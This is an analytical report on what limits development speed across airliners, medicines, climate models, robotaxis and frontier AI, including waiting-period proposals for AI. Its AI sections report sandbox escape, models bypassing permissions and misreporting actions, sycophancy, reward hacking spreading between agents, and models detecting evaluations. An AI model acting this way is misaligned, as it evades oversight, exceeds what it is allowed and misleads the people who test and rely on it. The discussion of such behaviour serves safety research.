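Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. However, The News International reported that in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in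 recent gains.

Writing code faster speeds up research only if coding was slowing it down, so the two companies could be getting different benefits from similar tools. METR's estimate is better evidence about Anthropic than the company's own account would be, but it doesn't establish how fast the whole industry is moving. If capability research doubles in speed and safety testing does not, testers will have half as long to examine each improvement.

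### Models that safety tests delayed

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs. Without more chips, ten weeks of computing would take about twelve.

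GPT-6 Astra came out in September. OpenAI planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved that model on 28 September. Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it reported its actions accurately. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

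The tests therefore changed a commercial decision, but they seem to have delayed OpenAI by only a month or two. The company also chose the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. In aviation, the FAA can refuse to let a manufacturer proceed, as it did when Boeing lacked a preliminary safety assessment for the 777X.

### Interactions inside models and between agents

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A persistent model that lacks permission to open a file it needs, for example, may find a way around the restriction instead of reporting the problem. Training that rewards finished tasks can encourage both useful persistence and rule-breaking.

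The flattering version of GPT-4o came from a similar interaction between changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update.

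Retraining does much of the redesign, as it does for other neural networks, but developers have to retest behaviour they did not mean to change. This is manageable for abilities with automated tests but harder for behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

Companies also run many models together as agents, programs that carry out tasks and exchange messages or results. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, tested about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

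The arithmetic resembles that of rework. Suppose a cheating agent has a 44% chance of spreading the cheating to each neighbour. If it has two neighbours not yet exposed, it produces 0.88 more cheating agents on average, and the spread dies out. If it has three, it produces 1.32, and the cheating grows until most of the network has been exposed. Real networks are more complicated, and some agents in the experiment may have had several cheating neighbours. But testing one agent by itself would miss the problem, just as testing aircraft components separately can miss an unintended function.

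### Why the evidence is getting harder to collect

A test can rank models only if some of them fail it. METR (2026) wrote in January that its collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Harder tasks take longer to prepare, partly because people have to attempt them too. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take 27 hours would require 1,620 hours of work, or about 40 working weeks. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks needed a year later will be about ten times as long.

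AI has so far given little help with designing safety tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't train models to design safety tests the way they train them on millions of problems with answers a program can check, because no program can reliably check whether a new safety test is good.

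#### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced exhaust fumes during them. An AI model could behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported testing a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

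Researchers at METR examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was bait.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave better as a result, but if it always did, the test results would be much weaker evidence. Suppose a model completes 10,000 tests without doing anything harmful. By the 3/p formula, testers could be 95% confident that harmful actions occur in no more than 0.03% of similar tasks. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one 96% of the time, only 400 of the tests show how it ordinarily behaves. The limit rises to 0.75%, 25 times as high. Repeating the same tests would not solve this, because the model would recognise those too. Testers need more realistic tests, or evidence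 from actual use.

### Proposals for a waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing capability research so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version.

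Critics say a waiting period would provide too little extra time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a computer model of AI progress to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days in the model. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

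For example, suppose researchers work twice as fast with the new model as they would without AI, and 1.8 times as fast with the old one. During a 60-day wait, they do as much work as they would in 108 days without AI, instead of 120. Once they can use the new model, they make up the 12-day difference in six days.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, welcomes the idea but wants a longer period. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that a period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so Lifland's estimate doesn't independently support their figure. He would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei considers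 a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects to the 14-day promise. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, even if all work stopped during each one. By contrast, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would benefit from the rules, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

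OpenAI has proposed capability thresholds instead of a fixed waiting period, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Thresholds would give developers a reason to collect good evidence, whereas they could satisfy a waiting period by doing nothing. But OpenAI has not said exactly where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass it. By contrast, an inspector can check a 60-day wait with a calendar and records of how the company used the model.

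### What testers could learn in 60 to 90 days

The critics mostly measure how much a waiting period would slow AI down, not how much it would help testing. In the example above, a 60-day wait sets the company back six days but gives testers the full 60.

With free copies of a model, testers could run a thousand at once. If each copy finished one task an hour, they would complete 1.44 million tasks in 60 days. If none went seriously wrong, testers could be 95% confident that the serious failure rate was below about two per million similar tasks. A service that handles 100 million such tasks a day could still have about 200 serious failures a day at that rate.

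Someone also has to notice the failures. If a person took five minutes to check each task, checking them all would keep about 350 people busy for the 60 days. Developers therefore need AI monitors to do most of the checking, and any failure the monitors miss would count as a success.

Evidence from real use would avoid some of the problems with artificial tests. Amodei's waiting period restricts only the use of a model to improve future ones, so a company could let a small group of customers use it for other work in the meantime, much as Waymo expanded in stages. Testers could compare how it behaves in ordinary work and in tests. But this would expose those customers to a model that testers had not finished examining, and even 90 days might be too short to reveal harm that builds up slowly or occurs only in unusual situations.

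Careful outside assessments also take time. METR's study of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, longer than a 60-day period but shorter than a 90-day one. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that models Anthropic had in mid-July, 16 weeks earlier, might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A 14-day wait would have ended long before anyone outside the company had reached either conclusion. Evaluators who already work inside a company could probably finish the next assessment sooner.

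A law would also have to specify what happens when testing finds a fault. Suppose testers find one on day 50 and the company retrains the model. Retraining could change other behaviour, as the thumbs-up reward did in GPT-4o. Restarting the 60 days would give companies a reason to leave minor faults unfixed, but without a restart, the company could start using the new version after only ten days of testing.

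## What sets the pace in each case, and how much of it AI can shorten

An airliner, a climate model and a chatbot all have parts that affect one another, but their makers need very different evidence before anyone can use them. For unfinished work, the actual times below count only the time up to December 2026.

| Case | Planned time | Actual time | One test cycle | Evidence needed before use | Can early versions fail? | Main cause of delay |
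|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777X | About 7 years | 13 years so far | Months | Catastrophic failures at most about once in a billion flight hours | No, test crews are on board | The evidence the FAA required and Boeing's poor preparation |
| Typical US weapon | Usually too short | 7–8 years | Months to years | Tests by the armed services | Sometimes | New designs and changing requirements |
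| Starship | 3.5 years to orbit (2019 forecast) | 10 years | 3 months | A launch must not endanger the public | Yes, with nobody on board | Faults that appeared only in flight |
| New medicine | Rarely announced | About 14 years | 2–4 years per trial phase | Benefits that outweigh the risks | No, serious harm usually ends the project | Waiting for patients and for effects to appear |
| Climate model | 6–8 years | 6–8 years | One night to several months | None required by law | Yes | Retuning and waiting for the simulated ocean to settle |
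| Waymo's taxi service | 8 years (2012 forecast) | Almost 12 years | Seconds in simulation, years on the road for rare events | The company's own safety case | Only with a driver ready to take over | Rare and varied situations |
| PilotEye | 4 years from application (2025 forecast) | More than 4 years | Almost 2 years per FAA audit | Major failures at most once in 100,000 flight hours | Partly, the pilot also looks out | No agreed method of proof |
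| OpenAI's GPT-6 | Not published | 13 months after GPT-5 | One night for automated tests | The developer's own tests | Often, the developer can withdraw it | Safety tests and safeguards |

### Where the five causes apply

A rough formula helps to separate the causes of delay:

development time ≈ N × t + P + W.

N is the number of test cycles, t is the average length of a cycle, P is the time it takes to prove that the final design is safe, and W is the time spent waiting for approval, money or decisions. Interactions between parts mainly raise N, because each correction can create another fault. The formula overstates the total time when developers run stages at the same time, as the makers of COVID-19 vaccines did.

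Climate modelling provides the clearest evidence that interactions between parts cause delay, because the Max Planck group had no regulators or patients to wait for. Interactions explain the 777X's long development less well, because the original 777 had more new parts and took about a third of the time. In medicine, interactions mostly cause projects to fail rather than to need rework.

Slow test cycles delay medicines and climate models, but development can take years even when tests are fast. The 15 flights of the complete Starship span only three and a half of its ten years of development. SpaceX spent much of the remaining time designing, building and testing the vehicle's parts.

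The need to prove that failures are rare dominates P for airliners and driverless cars. It matters less for medicines. Most trials are too small to rule out rare harm, and they take years mainly because companies have to show that the drug works.

Rules caused the 777X's delay in October 2025, when Boeing reported no new fault, and they are also delaying PilotEye. But Arizona let Waymo operate without first having to prove it was safe, and the Pentagon's most closely supervised programmes finished sooner than those with less supervision. Bad management probably explains much of the delay to the GPS control system. Funding helped COVID-19 vaccines arrive early, but decades of it have not produced an HIV vaccine.

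### How late large projects usually are

Most of the projects in the table took longer than planned, as large projects usually do. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, has collected records of such projects for decades. He told Thought Economics that only 8.5% of projects keep to both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also deliver the promised benefits. A project that finishes even one day late counts as a failure in these figures.

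His largest published comparison covers costs, not schedules. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compared the final costs of 11,011 projects with the estimates at the time of the decision to build, after removing inflation. These are some of the results:

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | Share that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
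| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Defence | 115 | 52% | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the difference to modularity. A solar farm repeats one factory-made unit thousands of times, while most nuclear plants are designed for a particular site. The researchers call products built from repeated units "modular natives" and put solar power, wind power, pipelines and electricity transmission in this group. These projects overran by 12% on average, and all the others by 54%.

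The two groups also differ in their extreme cases. In both, the share of projects that cost more than x times the estimate falls roughly as x^(−α) for large overruns. The modular group's α is 2.63, so only about one in six projects that cost at least twice the estimate also cost at least four times as much as estimated. For the other group, α is 0.97, and the share is about half. A distribution with α below 1 has no finite average, so a few extreme overruns can dominate any average of past projects. But 0.97 is so close to 1 that a slightly different fit would give a finite average.

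The comparison is weaker evidence for modularity than it looks. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how modular a project is, so the researchers chose the modular group by judgement, and the four types they chose were the four with the lowest overruns. Pipelines make up 71% of that group and IT projects 52% of the other, so the result partly reflects the difference between laying pipes and writing software. Solar farm builders buy finished panels, so their good record is little evidence of how long it takes to develop a panel.

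*How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compares the schedules of NASA's missions, most of which it designed individually, with those of SpaceX's missions, which reuse and gradually improve the same systems.

| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from decision to completion | 82 months | 49 months |
| Average schedule overrun | 57% | 40% |
| Median schedule overrun | 35% | 29% |
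| Average cost overrun | 90% | 1% |

SpaceX was faster, but all 15 of its missions with schedule data finished late, and the difference in schedule overruns was not statistically significant. Its cost record looks far better partly because Ansar and Flyvbjerg compared SpaceX's bids with what its customers paid, often under fixed-price contracts, which leaves out any extra costs SpaceX absorbed. The researchers accept that their method probably favours SpaceX, but calculate that the gap is too large for this to explain.

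### Forecasting from similar projects

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to need 18 to 30 months, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). Kahneman then asked a colleague how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

The team's first estimate came from an inside view, which means working through the tasks in a particular plan. The colleague's answer provided an outside view, based on what had happened to others. Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a method with three steps:

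1. Find a group of similar finished projects, called the reference class.
2. Work out how their results were spread, for example how many overran by more than 50%.
3. Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its estimate.

In the data behind *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a fifth of nuclear projects took more than twice as long as scheduled. A planner who wants an 80% chance of finishing on time should therefore double the engineers' estimate, for example from six years to 12, and can do so without knowing which part will fail.

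Reference class forecasting still requires someone to choose the class, although Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, describe the method as bypassing human judgement. The choice is hard for a new kind of product. In 2012 nobody had finished a driverless taxi service, so a forecast for one would have depended almost entirely on whether the chosen class was commercial vehicles, which took about two years to develop, airliners, which took seven, or medicines, which took 14. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) also acknowledges that the outside view can miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent.

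The UK has required the method for major public projects since 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 107 projects in the UK and the US and found that the UK's average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5% after the change. This doesn't necessarily mean that projects became cheaper, because a higher estimate also reduces the overrun. If a project costs £138 million, raising its estimate from £100 million to £131 million reduces the overrun from 38% to 5%, but the project still costs the same. Similarly, a realistic schedule prevents a missed deadline, but the public may wait just as long for the product.

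### The limit on speeding up one part

If AI makes only some stages of a project faster, the other stages limit the total saving. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with several processors, and engineers call it Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, the new time as a share of the old one is

(1 − f) + f/s.

Suppose a medicine takes 12 years to develop, seven of them in trials. Doing the other five years of work ten times faster cuts the total to 7 + 0.5 = 7.5 years. Doing it 100 times faster cuts the total to 7.05 years, and no speed-up of that work can bring the total below seven.

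Boeing took just over six years to reach the 777X's first flight and will have taken almost eight more if it delivers the first aircraft at the end of 2027. By the same calculation, if AI had made everything before the first flight ten times faster, the programme would still have taken eight and a half years instead of 14. That estimate is too optimistic, because the six years before the first flight included building and testing real aircraft.

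#### Fewer attempts

Amdahl's law treats the later stages as fixed, but a better design can shorten them or reduce how often a company has to repeat them. If each candidate drug has a chance p of success, a company needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. Raising p from 10% to 30% reduces the average from 10 attempts to 3.3.

How much time this saves depends on whether companies test their candidates one after another. If they test ten at once, the trials take seven years either way, but the chance that at least one drug succeeds rises from 65% to 97%.

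A success rate of 30% would also require AI to improve phase 2, where it has helped least. AI-designed drugs have done well in phase 1 but no better than others in phase 2. Even if all drugs matched the 75% phase 1 success rate of AI-designed drugs, phase 2 success would have to rise from 28% to 79% to bring the overall rate to 30%.

Better drugs can also shorten trials. If 3% of participants have a heart attack each year, a trial of 3,000 people needs more than nine years to show that a drug cuts the risk by a fifth, but only about a year if the drug halves it. Regulators may still want to follow patients for longer to look for side effects.

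### Amodei's forecast

The best-known optimistic forecast is in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It is about what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help with a given task. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from cleverer scientists, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five factors that could hold AI back. The last column adds an example of each from the cases above.

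| Factor | Amodei's example | Example from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time | A trial for scarred lungs treats each patient for a year |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the accelerator data to choose between theories | Nobody has measurements from a world with twice the carbon dioxide |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | A drug that worked in melanoma failed in bowel cancer with the same faulty protein |
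| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials | Boeing had to wait for approval before each phase of flights |
| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre | An engine that delivers power also produces heat and vibration |

Some of these limits could weaken over time. AI might invent laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, for example, or help reform the rules for trials.

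Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. His argument starts from the observation that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in the field. They include genome sequencing and CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He thinks that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for four reasons:

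- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck.
- Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool.
- Successful projects often had little money or began as afterthoughts, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than resources.
- Most do not depend on one another, so AI could work on many at the same time.

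He doubts that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

#### The delay before patients benefit

Amodei's forecast is compatible with Amdahl's law, which limits how much one project can be sped up, but not how many projects can be done. The delay between a discovery and a treatment still matters a lot. Suppose biologists normally make one major discovery a year, and AI raises this to ten. If each discovery takes seven years to become a treatment, patients get 37 new treatments in the first ten years, seven of them from discoveries made before AI arrived. If the delay is one year, they get 91. In the first five years, they get 41 treatments with the one-year delay but only five with the seven-year delay, the same number as without AI.

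Amodei expects a delay of about one year. He argues that trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to measure a small benefit. COVID-19 vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

The vaccines support part of this argument, since their large effect shortened the final trial. But the trial was also short because the virus was spreading quickly, and volunteers still had to wait three or four weeks between doses, depending on the vaccine. If Amodei's nine months start with the first volunteer in March 2020, approval after two months would have left only about a month to observe even that volunteer after the second dose. CRISPR itself is a less encouraging example, since scientists showed in 2012 that it could edit DNA as they chose, but regulators didn't approve the first treatment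 based on it until late 2023.

Ten times as many discoveries would also need far more trials. Companies already take a median of 16 months to enrol patients, so a shortage of volunteers could become a new limit unless the trials became much smaller.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the world over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They separate inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to use it, and argue that each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen.

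The last stage can take decades. Factories saw little benefit from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety bears most directly on development time. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms nobody. Driverless cars improve through a similar loop. Better software lets a company drive in harder conditions, which provides better data for the next version. But the company can expand only a little in each round, because a bad version could kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor say this loop took more than two decades.

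Suppose a company can safely drive ten times as many miles in each round as in the last, and each round takes two years. Going from 1,000 miles to a billion takes six rounds, or 12 years. AI that analysed the data instantly would shorten each round, but the cars would still have to drive the miles.

The argument works well for Waymo but less well for products that nobody has to approve, because safety slows each round of learning only if a regulator, a customer or the developer insists on it. The essay claims that consequential uses of AI already face very strong safety-related speed limits, and gives Epic's sepsis predictor as an example of why testing is hard. Yet hundreds of hospitals adopted that program before any large independent test. People can also ask a chatbot for medical advice before anyone has validated its answers.

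Faster AI research would not change Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion much. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they argue that many limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though everyone knows this is costly. They say their thesis is almost a tautology for people who share their view of how technology affects society. That makes it hard to refute, but it also means the thesis does not predict how many years a particular product will take.

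#### Their position in November 2026

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation to study these limits, which they call bottlenecks. They now describe advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects.

Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who believe superintelligence will remove every bottleneck, citing the forecast of a compressed century as an example. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and use the bottlenecks to resist change. They agree that clinical trials, not drug discovery, are the bottleneck in medicine, but ask what could make trials faster. They suggest studying what prevents companies from testing drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators could change.

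Their criticism of the compressed-century forecast is only partly fair to Amodei, whose essay lists the bottlenecks and proposes improving trials. The disagreement is about how quickly AI could help people get around these bottlenecks.

### Critics who expect more or faster change

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that institutions will adopt AI slowly, especially where safety matters. But it disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that AI therefore resembles earlier inventions, arguing that the slowness comes from institutions such as hospitals and companies. The essay also rejects electricity as a comparison, because earlier tools helped people think and AI can do the thinking itself. It considers social media and smartphones, which spread within years, a closer comparison.

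This dispute is about which past cases are the right comparison, a difficulty that also applied to forecasting driverless taxis in 2012. If AI is unlike anything before it, the record of earlier technologies could mislead in either direction. But this objection applies more to AI itself than to the products it helps to design. Past certification programmes would still be informative about an airliner designed by AI, because it would be the same kind of product.

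The essay's strongest technical example is predicting the shapes of proteins. Other methods had levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%, so people had not been close to any natural limit. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent about 50 years measuring, which supports Amodei's point that intelligence needs data.

Some people in AI safety think Amodei himself expects too little of AI. His forecast seems to assume that AI will stay only somewhat better than the best scientists for five to ten years, when it could become far more capable and much more numerous. They also doubt that anyone can be sure a bottleneck can't be avoided, since AI would put more thought into avoiding it than humanity ever has. Robots might run experiments ten times as fast as people. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei replies that AI will probably help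 build better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will limit what it achieves.

Robots could remove some delays by preparing samples at night and building prototypes faster, which would reduce t for rockets, cars and laboratory work. They could not shorten a six-month dosing study in rats. To save that time, AI would need a different test that predicts the same harm, and someone would have to show that the new test works.

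### The facts in dispute

Several of these disagreements are about facts that the cases can help to settle.

**How much of a trial's length comes from biology?** COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence for Amodei's one-year delay. The psoriasis pill zasocitinib is evidence against it. The drug works quickly and well in a common disease, but will still have taken about seven years to go from identification to an approval decision. If effective drugs for common diseases keep taking that long, weak drugs cannot be the main reason trials are slow.

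**Can computer models replace physical tests?** They seem most useful where someone has already collected the data, which is a problem for new drugs and new weapons because much of that data doesn't exist yet. General Motors could simulate how a car stops but had to measure how its brakes heat up. AI trained on decades of measurements forecasts weather very well, but it remains unreliable for climates that nobody has observed.

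**Can AI make candidates more likely to succeed?** Torcetrapib changed cholesterol levels as intended but harmed patients, because its designers had misunderstood the disease or missed the drug's other effects. Phase 2 results for drugs whose targets were chosen by AI will be the best test of whether AI can improve our understanding of disease. Rentosertib is one of the few such drugs so far.

**How fast can developers safely expand early use?** Waymo's staged growth supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, though its freeway recalls show that a company can still expand too soon. OpenAI could withdraw a flawed chatbot within days, so it could expand use in larger steps. Most safety-critical products are more like cars, because withdrawing them does not undo an injury.

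The rules for medical AI and for machine learning in aviation are both human constraints in Amodei's sense, but the FDA's rules changed much faster than aviation's. The FDA now lets makers of medical AI agree future updates with it in advance, which removes a review from each update. Aviation's first joint standard for machine learning will have taken about seven years by the time it is finished.

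**Does AI speed up its own development?** METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. But in open-ended tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. These findings are compatible because METR's estimate relies mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check, while the papers needed expert review. Faster AI research would bring powerful AI sooner, but would not by itself shorten a drug trial or an airliner's certification flights.
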